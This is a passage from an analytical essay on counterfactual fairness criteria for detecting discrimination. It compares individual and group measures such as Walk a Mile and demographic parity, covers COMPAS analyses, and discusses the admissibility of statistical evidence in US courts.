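The study measures how much accuracy a predictor loses by meeting the criterion if the causal model is right, but it provides no evidence that the model is right. The model defines knowledge as independent of race, so if segregated schooling lowers what some students know, for instance, the model has to treat this as an effect of race on grades and exam scores. Kusner and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method was bound to do well on a model that obeys its assumptions. They answer that researchers usually assess causal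 methods this way and that checking the causal model is a separate task.

One difficulty is that the survey includes only people who got into law school. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, discusses an example by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic in which a disability halves the time a person can study. Applicants who reach law school despite it are probably exceptional. A model that compares them with other disabled applicants, who are also exceptional, will rate them as average. Silva, one of the four creators of the criterion, replies that the analyst can build in the assumption that nobody would have scored worse without the disability. A sensible fair predictor will then rank a disabled applicant at least as high as a non-disabled one with the same score. This guarantees the direction of the adjustment but not that it is large enough.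 Silva agrees that such selection is a serious problem.

The loss of accuracy can also be intended. Suppose that customers avoid businesses whose owners belong to a certain ethnic group, so that more of those businesses fail. A bank that predicted every default perfectly would violate the criterion, because ethnicity is among the causes of default. Silva admits that a fair prediction may not help such an applicant if the business then fails and leaves debts. He would rather spread the risk through public or charitable funds, or tax incentives for banks. This policy is reasonable, but a bank can't adopt it by itself.

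### One person, or everyone with the same record

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, point out that the definition has two readings. The strict one requires the decision to be the same for each individual unit u, meaning each complete set of background factors:

y_a(u) = y_a′(u) for every u

The weaker one averages the differences over everyone who has the same group and the same covariates:

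Σ_u [y_a(u) − y_a′(u)] × P(u | x, a) = 0

Suppose an employer hired one of two women with identical records and rejected the other, but would have made the opposite decision about each if she were a man. Their average chance of being hired is one half whether they are women or men, so the employer meets the weaker version but fails the strict one for both women.

Kusner and colleagues considered a strict version and preferred the weaker one. Silva says that the two versions differ only in "essentially useless scenarios", for example when a predictor adds separate random noise in each world. He is right about software, because a program that calculates its output from recorded inputs gives everyone with the same group and covariates the same actual result. If their counterfactual results have the same distribution as the actual ones, each counterfactual result must also equal that value.

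Human decisions are different because a manager may react to things that aren't in any file, so people with the same record can get different results. Silva replies that he and his colleagues designed the criterion for building predictors and had little interest in diagnosing existing decisions. Anyone who uses it to test a manager's past decisions therefore has to say which version they mean.

Even the strict version can miss discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up in which women perform one point better than men on average, while a biased executive pays men one point more for the same performance:

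performance = −A + U_W

salary = A + performance + U_Y

A is 1 for men and 0 for women. If each woman had been a man, she would have performed one point worse but received one point more for being male, so her salary would have been the same. The company therefore meets the criterion, although it pays women less than their work is worth by its own standard.

Silva replies that the analyst should use a path-specific version, which tests only the paths of influence that someone has judged unfair. In this case, an effect of sex on performance might be acceptable, but a direct effect on salary would not be. Kusner and colleagues sketch such a version for graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted men at a higher rate than women. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected more of their applicants. Under the basic criterion, this pattern counts against the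 university because sex influenced the choice of department. The path-specific version lets the analyst treat the choice as the applicant's own. Whether it was her own is a moral question that the analyst has to answer before starting the calculation.

### Equations that no experiment can check

The start-up also illustrates the most serious objection to the criterion. Plečko and Bareinboim change one equation, so that the unrecorded factor U_W works in opposite directions for men and women:

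performance = −A + U_W for women, and −A − U_W for men

A man with a performance of 1 and a U_Y of 0 earns a salary of 2. Under the original equation, his U_W is 2. As a woman he would have performed at 2 and earned 2, so the company treated him fairly. Under the new equation, his U_W is −2. As a woman he would have performed at −2 and earned −2, so being a man raised his salary by 4.

Both models produce the same data, because U_W follows a bell curve centred on zero and reversing its sign has no observable effect. An experiment that assigned sex at random could not tell the models apart either, because it would show how men and women perform but not how the same person would perform as a man and as a woman.

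The correlation between people's performance as men and as women is 1 in the original model and −1 in the altered model, the two extremes. Any value in between fits the data equally well. If the correlation were 0.5, a woman two standard deviations above the average for women would, as a man, be about one standard deviation above the average for men, give or take 0.87 standard deviations.

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that this problem arises whenever group membership affects covariates that in turn affect the decision. Even an analyst who knows every arrow in the causal diagram cannot then determine from data whether either version of the criterion is met. Under their standard assumptions, the same data and diagram are enough to determine average effects for whole groups. An analyst can resolve the problem with a further assumption, for example that people would keep their rank if they changed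 groups. For job performance this is far more believable than a complete reversal, but analysts assume the implied correlation of exactly 1 for convenience and have not established it from data.

Kusner and colleagues concede that any part of a model still untested after it has passed every available test is conjecture, which the analyst should revise when new data contradict it. They see openness as the model's advantage, because an analyst who claims that positive and negative effects on individuals don't cancel out is making a counterfactual claim anyway, and the equations let others examine and challenge it.

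A second response is to use several models at once. *When Worlds Collide* (2017), from the creators of the criterion, trains a predictor to be approximately fair under each of several hand-made causal models. Valério and colleagues automate the search for models. They repeatedly resample the data and run an algorithm that looks for causal diagrams compatible with each sample and with the analyst's restrictions. They then calculate the counterfactuals under every diagram found. With ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible diagrams, too many to draw by hand.

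The restrictions strongly affect the results. In one of their artificial datasets, a logistic regression gave some people an unfavourable prediction, and they estimated what share of these predictions would become favourable if the person's group changed. With no restrictions, the average estimate was 21%, with an interval from 0 to 60%. It rose to 58% when they specified that group membership came before the two covariates, and fell to 0.4% when they instead ruled out any effect of group membership on the first covariate.

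They also trained three classifiers on the COMPAS file to predict reoffending, without giving them race as an input. They assumed that race, age and sex came before a person's criminal record, and the search returned 352 diagrams. Changing White defendants to Black turned between 27% and 42% of the predictions of no reoffending into predictions of reoffending, depending on the classifier. The intervals were narrow, and for one classifier both ends were 28.8%.

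Rho and colleagues derived a zero effect of race from the same file, but they tested the COMPAS scores themselves rather than newly trained classifiers. More importantly, the two teams made different assumptions about unrecorded causes. The algorithm that Valério and colleagues use assumes that no unrecorded factor influences two variables at once. Since race comes first, any correlation between race and criminal record must then be an effect of race. Rho and colleagues allow unrecorded common causes, which account for the correlation in their diagram. The narrow intervals therefore reflect agreement among diagrams that all exclude such causes, which is a debatable assumption.

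The third response is to give up on a single answer and calculate bounds. *PC-Fairness* (2019) treats this as an optimisation problem, looking for the largest and smallest effects that any model compatible with the data and the diagram could produce. Rho and colleagues instead draw thousands of compatible models at random and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For women in the COMPAS file, they estimate how much the probability of a score above 5 would change if the women had been men:

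| Women's record | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour charge, at most two priors | +0.079 | +0.474 |
| Felony charge, at most two priors | −0.063 | +0.310 |
| Misdemeanour charge, more than two priors | −0.356 | +0.066 |
| Felony charge, more than two priors | −0.408 | −0.020 |

A woman with a misdemeanour charge and few priors would have been between 8 and 47 percentage points more likely to get a high score as a man. Two of the four ranges include zero, so the direction of the effect is uncertain for those women. 5% of the sampled models fall outside the limits, so the limits are not worst cases. Each row describes women with the same charge level and a similar number of priors, which is as close to the individual as these data allow.

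*CAFE* (2026) predicts counterfactual outcomes for individuals and had lower error than seven other methods on six of seven artificial datasets. Its tests use models in which the unrecorded factors are added to the effects of the recorded ones, and under that assumption each person has only one possible counterfactual outcome. The method can estimate that outcome more accurately, but an analyst can't use it to check whether the assumption holds for a real workforce.

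### Whether race can be switched

The calculations so far have assumed that an analyst can change a person's race or sex while they remain the same person. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this is a mistake for race. Her objection differs from the familiar complaint that nobody can change a driver's race at the moment of a police stop. She accepts that researchers can get around such practical limits, for example by changing the name on an application.

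Kohler-Hausmann objects to the idea of two otherwise identical people who differ only in race. She holds, as she says most academics and judges do, that racial categories come from history, not biology. In the United States, slavery, segregation, immigration law and unequal access to housing and jobs created these categories, which now affect how people interpret almost everything else about a person. Observers interpret a hooded sweatshirt differently on a Black teenager than on a White one. If so, an analyst who changes the teenager's race but keeps the sweatshirt also changes what the sweatshirt means. To isolate race as a treatment, the analyst has to reduce it to signs such as skin colour or a name, which she thinks leaves out what makes racial discrimination wrong. She argues that detecting discrimination requires an account of what the categories mean in society and a moral theory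 of how people should be treated given those meanings.

Silva calls a related argument an "old favorite zombie". The argument is that race cannot be a cause because it is a bundle of many things and no single intervention controls them all. But Kohler-Hausmann doesn't rest her case on whether anyone can intervene, so his criticism misses her main point.

Kusner and colleagues have a better reply, which is to treat a change of race as shorthand for several more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. One is a change in perceived race, the race a decision-maker believes a person to be. Bertrand and Mullainathan changed perceived race in their résumé experiment, and their result does not depend on a theory of what race is.

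Perceived race works well for a decision made at one moment by someone who reacts to a name or a face. It covers much less than the original criterion, in which race can also affect where a person grew up or how often the police stopped them. Perceived race can also be hard to measure. Kohler-Hausmann describes a 2015 case in which the Justice Department accused a North Carolina sheriff of targeting Latino drivers. The department's expert had two observers sit in parked cars and record which of the drivers breaking traffic laws looked Hispanic. The judge excluded the study because the observers had followed no stated standard for deciding who looked Hispanic.

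In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) keep the protected characteristic as it is and imagine different starting circumstances. If a bank has turned down a Black applicant, the analyst asks what else would have had to be different for this person, still Black, to get the loan. The analyst could then check whether Black applicants typically need larger differences than White applicants do. This approach respects Kohler-Hausmann's objection, but it leaves unanswered whether this applicant would have got the loan if White, which is the question the criterion was meant to answer.

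Her argument is also a stronger objection to attribute flips than to structural counterfactuals. An attribute flip requires people who are identical except for race, and she denies that such people exist. A structural counterfactual lets the rest of the record change with race, so it can represent some of the history she describes. But it still needs background factors, such as talent or knowledge, that would be the same whatever the person's race, and a thorough constructivist may doubt that there are any.

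### The dispute over demographic parity

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, so that a lender, for example, approves the same share of men and women. An analyst can check it with a simple table. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are nearly equivalent. If they were right, the work on structural equations would be unnecessary, and counterfactual fairness, the best-known individual criterion, would really be a group criterion.

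Half of their argument holds if a fair predictor depends only on background factors that are independent of group membership. Every group then has the same distribution of inputs and so must have the same distribution of predictions. Silva accepts this for the simplest causal models. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a similar result for the Berkeley example, assuming that no unrecorded factor influences more than one of the variables.

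Demographic parity gives an analyst an easy first check, as Rosenblatt and Witter note. When the conditions hold, a predictor that violates it can't be counterfactually fair, whatever the causal model's equations. The COMPAS scores show why the conditions matter. They violate demographic parity by race but are counterfactually fair in the analysis by Rho and colleagues, whose causal diagram contains unrecorded common causes of race and score.

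In the other half of their argument, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and declare its predictions to be the background factor. The predictions qualify as a background factor because they are independent of group membership, so the predictor is fair in the resulting causal model. The proof is valid, and they say openly that they are choosing the model themselves.

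Silva objects that calling a column of predictions a background factor doesn't make it one, because a background factor is a claim about how the world works. His counterexample is a predictor that expresses each person's test score as a number of standard deviations above or below their own group's average. The distribution of predictions is then the same in every group, so demographic parity holds. Whether the predictor is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between a person's score in one group and the score they would have had in the other, and the data are compatible with a correlation of either 1 or 0.5. If it is 1, someone two standard deviations above average stays there after a change of group, so the predictor is fair. If it is 0.5, the same person's prediction drops from 2 to about 1 on average, so the predictor is unfair.

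Silva is right about this if the criterion is meant as a test. An analyst who can choose the causal model after seeing the predictions can make any predictor that satisfies parity pass, including one that treats many individuals badly.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, study a level 2 model in which a student's ability is independent of sex and influences coursework. They prove that counterfactual fairness in this model is the same as demographic parity among students of equal ability. Demographic parity across all students is not enough. Suppose that half of each sex has high ability, and that a predictor gives 80 to high-ability men and low-ability women and 40 to everyone else. Half the men and half the women get 80, so the predictor satisfies demographic parity, but men and women of equal ability get scores 40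 points apart.

Their method corrects an existing predictor without retraining it. It ranks each student among those of the same sex and similar ability, then replaces the student's prediction with an average of the predictions for men and women at that rank and ability. They prove that the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of students in the data, so halving the guaranteed limit on unfairness takes about eight times as many students. The guarantee assumes that the analyst already has the correct formula for calculating a student's ability from their sex and coursework.

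## How group and individual results can disagree

Walk a Mile and the criterion by Kusner and colleagues differ in two respects at once, so when they disagree about an employer it isn't obvious why. With Walk a Mile, the analyst averages over a group and holds the covariates fixed. With counterfactual fairness, the analyst tests every record separately and lets the covariates change along with the group. These choices are independent of each other, which gives four possible tests:

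| | Covariates held fixed | Covariates allowed to change |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged over a group | Walk a Mile | Average structural effect on the group |
| Separate for each individual | Equal-opportunity criterion | Counterfactual fairness |

*Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* (Wang, Sridhar and Blei, 2019) defines the equal-opportunity criterion, which an admissions decision meets if changing an applicant's sex but not her test score leaves her chance of admission the same. The average structural effect is how much belonging to a group changes its members' average outcome, including any effect through their covariates.

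Matloff's argument for a single number concerns only the choice of row. A lawyer could accept it and still want the number to include the effect of sex on occupation. The columns are easy to confuse because the field uses similar terms for both. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) pairs each person with a counterfactual counterpart who differs only in the protected characteristic. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), a loan applicant's counterfactual twin may also differ in other features that the protected characteristic influences.

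### Averaging over a group

Suppose 200 women at a company ask for a pay rise. Half work in job A, where the company approves 30% of women's requests and 50% of men's. The other half work in job B, where it approves 70% of women's requests and 50% of men's. Job is the only covariate that matters.

The company approves 30 of 100 requests from women in job A and 70 of 100 from women in job B, or 50% overall. If it treated these women as if they were men, it would approve 50 in each job, again 50% overall. The group gap is therefore zero, but the individual gap is −20 percentage points for every woman in job A and +20 for every woman in job B.

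Kusner and colleagues reject average effects for this reason. They point out that a rule constraining only the average permits strong discrimination against half the individuals if the other half are favoured equally strongly. They were discussing structural effects, but the arithmetic is the same when the covariates stay fixed. Collecting more data doesn't help. With 200,000 women in the same proportions, the gap would still be zero, and its tiny standard error would make the reassuring result look even more secure.

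Walk a Mile has a partial safeguard because it also gives a figure for the men. Suppose 150 of 200 men work in job A and 50 in job B, and their actual approval rate is 50%. If they were treated as women, they would get 45 approvals in job A (30% of 150) and 35 in job B (70% of 50). Their overall rate would be 40%, a gap of 10 points.

A company that ignores sex couldn't produce both a zero gap for women and a 10-point gap for men, so an analyst who reports both directions would notice a problem. If the men were split evenly between the jobs, both gaps would be zero and the analyst would miss it.

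Demographic parity has the same weakness. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a university could satisfy it even if the only women it admitted were those who had faced few barriers.

A zero group gap rules out discrimination if all the individual gaps have the same sign. An analyst who is confident that nobody at the company favours women can therefore conclude from a zero gap that there is no discrimination, but needs evidence other than the average to justify that confidence.

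One fix is to average the sizes of the individual gaps, ignoring their signs, which gives 20 points in the pay-rise example. But random errors then no longer cancel out. If a company treated everyone alike, but small samples put the estimated gap at +5 points in some jobs and −5 in others, the ordinary average would correctly be close to zero, while the average size would be 5. An analyst who uses the average size has to work out how large it would be by chance alone.

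### Holding the covariates fixed or letting them change

The columns of the table can disagree about a single person whose record and background are fully known, where there is nothing to average. Take the test score from the previous section, X = A + U, in which belonging to group 1 adds one point. Imagine that members of group 1 have access to coaching. One member has A = 1 and U = 2, and so a score of 3. An employer could predict performance from the score alone or subtract the point for coaching:

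| Prediction | Actual result | Group flipped, score kept at 3 | Group changed, score recalculated as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ŷ = X | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ŷ = X − A | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A prediction based on the score alone passes the attribute flip because it stays at 3. It fails the structural test because this person would have scored only 2 without the coaching. Subtracting the point reverses both results, because the flip then raises the prediction from 2 to 3 and the structural change leaves it at 2.

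The same happens to everyone in both groups. If the employer subtracts the point, every individual passes counterfactual fairness, yet Walk a Mile gives a gap of −1 for group 1 and +1 for group 0. If the employer uses the raw score, both group gaps are zero, but every individual fails. Walk a Mile is therefore not a summary of counterfactual fairness, since individual differences of zero can't average to −1.

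Kusner and colleagues regard this kind of flip as a comparison between different people, because someone in group 0 with a score of 3 must have a U of 3, not 2. They consider such comparisons useful for some purposes, but these comparisons don't test whether group membership changed the result for one person.

Whether that makes the flip the wrong test depends on what the coaching does. If it makes people better at the job, the employer has a good reason to use the raw score. If it only makes them better at the test, X − A is the more accurate measure of ability, but using it means giving different results to people with the same score because of their group. The equations are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the flip is the wrong test.

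Wang and colleagues show the conflict in a simulation of 5,000 university applicants. The admissions committee favours men over women with the same test score, and being male also adds two points to a score out of 100. A model trained on the committee's decisions gives a woman with a score of 85 a 67% chance of admission and a man with the same score 84%. Their correction for equal opportunity gives both 77%. Their correction for counterfactual fairness, which they call affirmative action, gives the woman 78% and the man 76%, because a woman who scored 85 would have scored 87 as a man. This second correction still fails the attribute flip, but by 2 percentage points instead of 17.

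Their further claim that a decision cannot meet both criteria is too strong, because rejecting everyone would meet both. A more useful predictor would also meet both if it relied only on covariates that group membership doesn't influence, because a structural counterfactual would leave its inputs unchanged. Their example has no such covariate, as the test score is the only information besides sex.

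Wang and colleagues also link the columns to the law, arguing that an equal-opportunity decision eliminates disparate treatment and a counterfactually fair one addresses disparate impact. This works better than matching the legal categories to individual and group tests, since disparate treatment does concern the use of the protected characteristic itself. But counterfactual fairness matches disparate impact law only loosely. An employer can defend a test that has a disparate impact by showing that the job requires it, while the basic version of counterfactual fairness has no such exception.

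### The individual gaps inside Walk a Mile

Matloff contrasts his single number with pointwise methods, but his own procedure produces a counterfactual prediction for each person before it averages them. The full table of group pairs requires a model of the person's own group as well, so the analyst can apply that model to the same record and subtract. For a member of group i with covariates x, the estimated individual gap is

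μ̂_i(x) − μ̂_j(x)

The analyst can therefore report these gaps without extra data or modelling. In the pay-rise example, a list of individual gaps would reveal the problem. Matloff objects to presenting so many figures to a jury, but that is no reason for an analyst not to examine them.

Such a gap doesn't show how any one person was affected, because both terms are conditional means, or averages over people with the same covariates. In job A, 30 of the 100 women got a pay rise, and 50 would have got one if they had all been men.

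Those figures don't determine which 50 women would have been approved as men. They might be the 30 who were approved plus 20 of the 70 the company turned down. At the other extreme, all 50 might come from the 70, if the company approved the other 30 for reasons that would not apply to them as men. So between 20 and 50 of the 70 were turned down because of their sex. Without further information, the probability that any one of the 70 was turned down for that reason is between 29% and 71%.

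In job B, the range is wider still. The company turned down 30 women there, and 50 of the 100 would have got a rise as men. Those 50 could include all of the 30 or none of them. The probability that a rejected woman in job B would have succeeded as a man is therefore anywhere from 0 to 100%, even though women in job B do better than men on average. (These calculations take the 50% as correct. If an unrecorded difference between the sexes affects approval, the ranges shift too.)

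Statisticians call this the probability of sufficiency, the chance that a change of group would have changed a decision, given the actual decision. Kusner and colleagues consider it useful for assessing an existing decision process but less natural for designing a new predictor, because the designer has no decision to condition on yet. It is closer than the individual gap to what someone who has been rejected wants to know.

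The uncertainty disappears if a program makes the decision and the analyst can run it. The analyst changes the recorded sex, leaves everything else alone and sees whether the output changes. This answers the attribute-flip question for one person without averaging over similar people.

### From the whole population to one person

So far, "group" and "individual" have been two separate categories, but there are several levels between them. Plečko and Bareinboim arrange measures of discrimination by how narrowly they define the people in the average. For people who meet a condition E, such as being a woman or being a woman under 40, the average effect of group membership is

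Σ_u [y_1(u) − y_0(u)] × P(u | E)

Here u is a complete set of background factors, y_1(u) and y_0(u) are the outcomes for someone with those factors in group 1 and in group 0, and P(u | E) is the proportion of people meeting condition E who have those factors. Narrowing E changes the weights P(u | E) but not the differences in the square brackets, and a narrower average leaves less room for those differences to cancel out.

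Their example is a start-up that bases hiring on sex, age and whether the applicant has a doctorate. Among younger applicants, women are 20 percentage points less likely to be hired than men with the same education, and among older applicants the same gap runs in the opposite direction. Half of all applicants are young, and women are somewhat more likely than men to be young. The table shows what an analyst would find at each level. Its last column applies to structural counterfactuals in general.

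| People in the average | Effect of being a woman in this example | Can data and a causal diagram determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | None | Yes |
| Women | 3 to 4 points less likely to be hired | Yes |
| Younger women | 20 points less likely | Yes |
| Younger women without a doctorate | 0% hired, instead of 20% | Not in general |
| One such woman | Decisive for one in five, irrelevant for the rest | Not in general |

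Walk a Mile belongs in the second row because it averages over the members of one group. It would detect discrimination here that an average over all applicants misses, and would show that men do slightly better when treated as women, since more of the men are older. But it detects only a small part of a 20-point effect, and would detect nothing if both sexes had the same mix of ages.

The last two rows show how a single rate for a group of similar people can cover different individual results. Under this company's formula, no younger woman without a doctorate gets a job, while 20% of the equivalent men do. One in five of these women would therefore have got a job as a man, and sex made no difference for the rest, but the data don't show which women are in which group.

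An average over a narrower group can also show a smaller effect. In a second version of the example, a company favours men by 10 points, except among applicants whose education is above a certain level, for whom the effect is zero. The average effect across all applicants is 9.2 points. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine the company arguing in court that the highly educated applicants are the ones it cares about, and they say, correctly, that its claim about them is accurate. But an average of 9.2 implies that only about 8% of applicants are in this group, and the other 92% still face the full disadvantage.

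### What follows from what

Plečko and Bareinboim call one measure more powerful than another if a zero on the first guarantees a zero on the second. As long as the analyst uses the same kind of counterfactual throughout, these implications hold:

- If the effect is zero for every person, it is zero for every set of people with the same record, for every group and for the whole population.
- If the average effect for a group is not zero, it is not zero for at least one member.
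- If the decision procedure makes no direct use of group membership, the effect with covariates held fixed is zero at every level.

The last of these allows an analyst to infer discrimination from a gap. If the causal assumptions are right, a nonzero true gap means that group membership entered the decision directly. An estimated gap also has to be larger than sampling error could explain.

None of the three holds in reverse. The average effect on a group can be zero even when its members are affected in opposite directions, as in the pay-rise example. The same is true of the average across people with the same record, since two people who share a record can be affected in opposite directions. The effect of using sex directly can also average out to zero, as it does among all applicants to the start-up.

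Inferring one column of the first table from another is also unsafe. For both groups and individuals, a zero effect with the covariates fixed doesn't imply a zero effect when they change, or vice versa. However, the total effect is zero if both the direct effect and the effect through the covariates are zero. When the employer in the coaching example subtracts a point, the direct effect of belonging to group 1 is −1 and the effect through the score is +1, so the total is zero although neither part is.

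The more powerful measures require stronger assumptions. For averages over everyone, over a group or over people of the same age, Plečko and Bareinboim need only a rough causal diagram. The analyst lists the covariates that group membership influences, such as education, and those that it doesn't, such as age. The result doesn't depend on how the covariates within each list affect one another. Unrecorded factors may link group membership to age, but the analyst must assume they create no other links between group membership, the two lists and the outcome, which is already a demanding assumption for most personnel files.

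The diagram is no longer enough once the condition includes something that group membership influences, such as a doctorate, because nobody can observe whether a woman with a doctorate would also have had one as a man.

Their theorem on this is broad enough to cover effects with the covariates held fixed, but the individual gap in Walk a Mile is an exception. The analyst starts from a person's actual group and complete record and keeps the record as it is, so there is no need to work out what the covariates would have been. If no unrecorded factor connects the outcome with group membership or the covariates, the gap equals the difference between two averages in the data. The averages needed for the bottom left cell of the first table are therefore much easier to obtain than those for the bottom right, although both tests are "individual". The assumptions a test needs can depend more on what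 it holds fixed than on whether it averages.

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) notes that counterfactual fairness does not necessarily produce group fairness. This is true for group criteria that measure something other than the average structural effect, such as demographic parity and Walk a Mile. The average structural effect must be zero for any group if the decision is counterfactually fair to each of its members.

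## The arguments for giving a court one number

Since Walk a Mile already involves a prediction for every person, giving a court only the average is a choice about presentation. Matloff's case for that choice comes down to four claims:

- Judges and jurors understand one number better than many, and better than conditional rates.
- Evidence in court needs a measure of its error.
- One number per pair of groups makes it easier to compare policies, models and groups.
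- A statement about a whole group helps jurors to empathise.

An expert could accept all four arguments and still give the court more than one number, for example by opening with the group gap and saving the breakdown for the written report.

### Understanding one number

Matloff points out that the Federal Judicial Center, an agency chaired by the Chief Justice, commissioned a guide to statistics for judges. He reasons that if judges need a guide, jurors need simple methods even more.

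Experiments with lay people give this some support. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, ran two online surveys in which they explained a fairness rule in plain words and asked nine questions about it. In the first survey the rule was demographic parity, and the 147 participants got 6.2 of the nine questions right on average. In the second, 349 people each received one of four hiring rules at random:

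- Demographic parity: the employer makes offers to the same share of male and female applicants.
- Equal false negative rates: among qualified applicants, the employer turns down the same share of men and women.
- Equal false positive rates: among unqualified applicants, the employer makes offers to the same share of men and women.
- Equalised odds: both error rates are the same for men and women.

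The average score was 53% after the researchers dropped questions that did not measure understanding consistently. Seven of the original nine questions had only two possible answers, so this is close to what guessing would produce.

Allowing for education, people who had the false negative rule scored 11 percentage points lower than people who had demographic parity. This partly fits Matloff's suspicion of conditional quantities. But the false positive rule is just as conditional, and its five-point disadvantage could easily be chance. Saha and colleagues think the false negative rule was hard because it directs attention to qualified people who don't get the job, and several participants said they couldn't see why an employer would reject them. (The scores also come from different sets of questions, four for the false negative rule and seven for demographic parity.)

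Lawyers should probably worry more that, in the second survey, people's confidence that they could apply the rule was unrelated to their scores. A juror who feels sure of having followed the expert may therefore be wrong. In the first survey, 57 of 146 people admitted relying at least partly on their own ideas of fairness instead of the rule, and these people tended to understand the rule less well.

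All four rules compare rates between groups, and none is counterfactual. Survey respondents also didn't have to make sense of a long list of individual results, so the surveys provide little evidence on how presenting one number compares with presenting many.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, came closer to that contrast. They trained a model on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending, and the unmodified version used race as an input. They then asked 160 online workers to each rate the fairness of six predictions on a seven-point scale. Some workers saw an explanation of the whole model, such as how much weight each characteristic had, while others saw an explanation of the particular case. In one type of case explanation, an attribute flip, workers read, for instance, that a defendant called Nolan would have received the opposite prediction if he had been Caucasian.

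In two of each worker's six cases, changing the defendant's race reversed the prediction. Workers generally rated these cases as less fair than the other four, and the difference was larger among those who saw case explanations. The contrast was clearest between workers who saw the attribute flip and those who saw the list of weights (p = 0.02). So a description of the whole model made it harder to notice which defendants it treated unfairly.

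Dodge and colleagues measured opinions about fairness rather than understanding, and their model-wide explanations were lists of weights or percentages, not a single group gap. The result is evidence against the idea that lay people always do better with a summary, but not against Walk a Mile. Neither experiment compares Walk a Mile with counterfactual fairness. A direct test would present the same employer's records to two sets of mock jurors, as a group gap to one set and as individual gaps to the other, and ask both what the employer had done.

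Even a single figure can defeat a judge. Hersch and Bullock (2014), in *The Use and Misuse of Econometric Evidence in Employment Discrimination Cases*, describe the appeal in EEOC v. Sears, which concerned women who applied for sales jobs. The statistics included z-values, which give the distance between the actual result and the expected one in standard errors. The court called a z-value of 3.6 "barely statistically significant" and one of 2.9 less than significant. In fact, chance alone would produce differences that large about three times in 10,000 and four times in 1,000. (Hersch and Bullock put both below one in 1,000, which is right only for the first.)

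Matloff wants a standard error with every gap, so his one number is really two, and the Sears judges had trouble with the second.

### Error estimates and the rules on expert evidence

Matloff says that standard errors are vital in litigation because "case law requires it". He has in mind Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), in which the Supreme Court told trial judges to keep out unreliable scientific testimony. A later case extended this to all expert testimony. The Court listed five things a judge might consider:

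- whether anyone can test the technique, or has tested it
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether there are standards for carrying it out
- whether the scientific community generally accepts it

*Rule 702* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (U.S. Code, 2023) now governs the admission of expert testimony, and its text doesn't mention error rates. The side that calls the expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable methods, and that the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. The committee that revised the rule in 2000 explained in a note that it had not tried to codify the Daubert factors and that no single factor is necessarily decisive.

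An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2023 added the words "more likely than not." It was meant to "clarify and emphasize" that the expert's side must meet every requirement before the judge admits the testimony, according to the law firm Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*. The amendment is a reason to take more care with an analysis, but it doesn't require standard errors.

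Matloff's statement is therefore too strong. It also conflates a method's rate of error, which is how often it gives the wrong answer, with its standard error. A biased method can have a small standard error and still be wrong nearly every time, as his random forest was on the résumé data. Checking a method against a randomised experiment is more informative about its rate of error than the bootstrap is.

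Elsewhere he says only, and correctly, that methods that ignore sampling variability may be vulnerable to challenge in court. In two 1977 decisions, the Supreme Court treated differences of more than "two or three standard deviations" as grounds for suspecting something other than chance. Some lower courts have since applied a fixed threshold. Hersch and Bullock describe a 2004 case, Thomas, in which a federal court barred an expert from presenting her analysis because the results were not significant at the 5% level. An expert with no standard error would have had an even weaker case for presenting an analysis to that court.

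Hersch and Bullock propose that tests in employment cases should always be one-sided, meaning that the expert looks only for worse treatment of the protected group, and that significance at the 10% level should be enough. Together these changes would lower the threshold for claimants from 1.96 standard errors to 1.28. The proposal is reasonable if the claimants' group is fixed in advance. It's risky with a table of group gaps, because an analyst could choose the direction after seeing the results, which would double the rate of false findings from 10% to 20%.

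Kaye and Stern's *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (2025) is the current version of the judges' guide that Matloff mentions. It is part of a manual that courts are likely to consult when ruling on expert evidence, according to the law firm Dechert's briefing *New Manual On Scientific Evidence Offers Updated Rule 702 Roadmap For Courts* (2026). Kaye and Stern say that most statistical methods used in litigation appear in textbooks or journals and generally satisfy important parts of Daubert. A judge can still exclude a sound method if the expert applied it badly or if it doesn't fit the problem. But the two sides often argue about how much weight the evidence deserves rather than whether the jury should hear it.

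An expert who wants to use Walk a Mile is therefore probably better off presenting it as the Peters-Belson method, which is the same calculation and has been used for decades. Presenting it as a new fairness criterion invites questions about peer review and acceptance.

Counterfactual fairness is harder to defend under the first Daubert factor, testability, because data often can't settle which structural equations are correct, and an opposing lawyer could ask how anyone would know that the chosen ones are. This is a better reason to prefer a group average in court than the availability of standard errors, which analysts can also calculate for individual predictions.

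### Averages, single cases and false alarms

Those standard errors would usually be large. Suppose a firm has 100 job grades with 25 men and 25 women in each. Salaries within a grade have a standard deviation of $10,000 for each sex, and the firm underpays women by $2,000 in every grade. The standard error of the estimated difference in one grade is

10,000 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 2,828

so chance could easily produce a $2,000 difference. The average of 100 independent differences has a standard error one tenth as large, $283, and the same $2,000 is now about seven standard errors. An analyst who tested each grade separately would find a significant difference in only about 11 of them.

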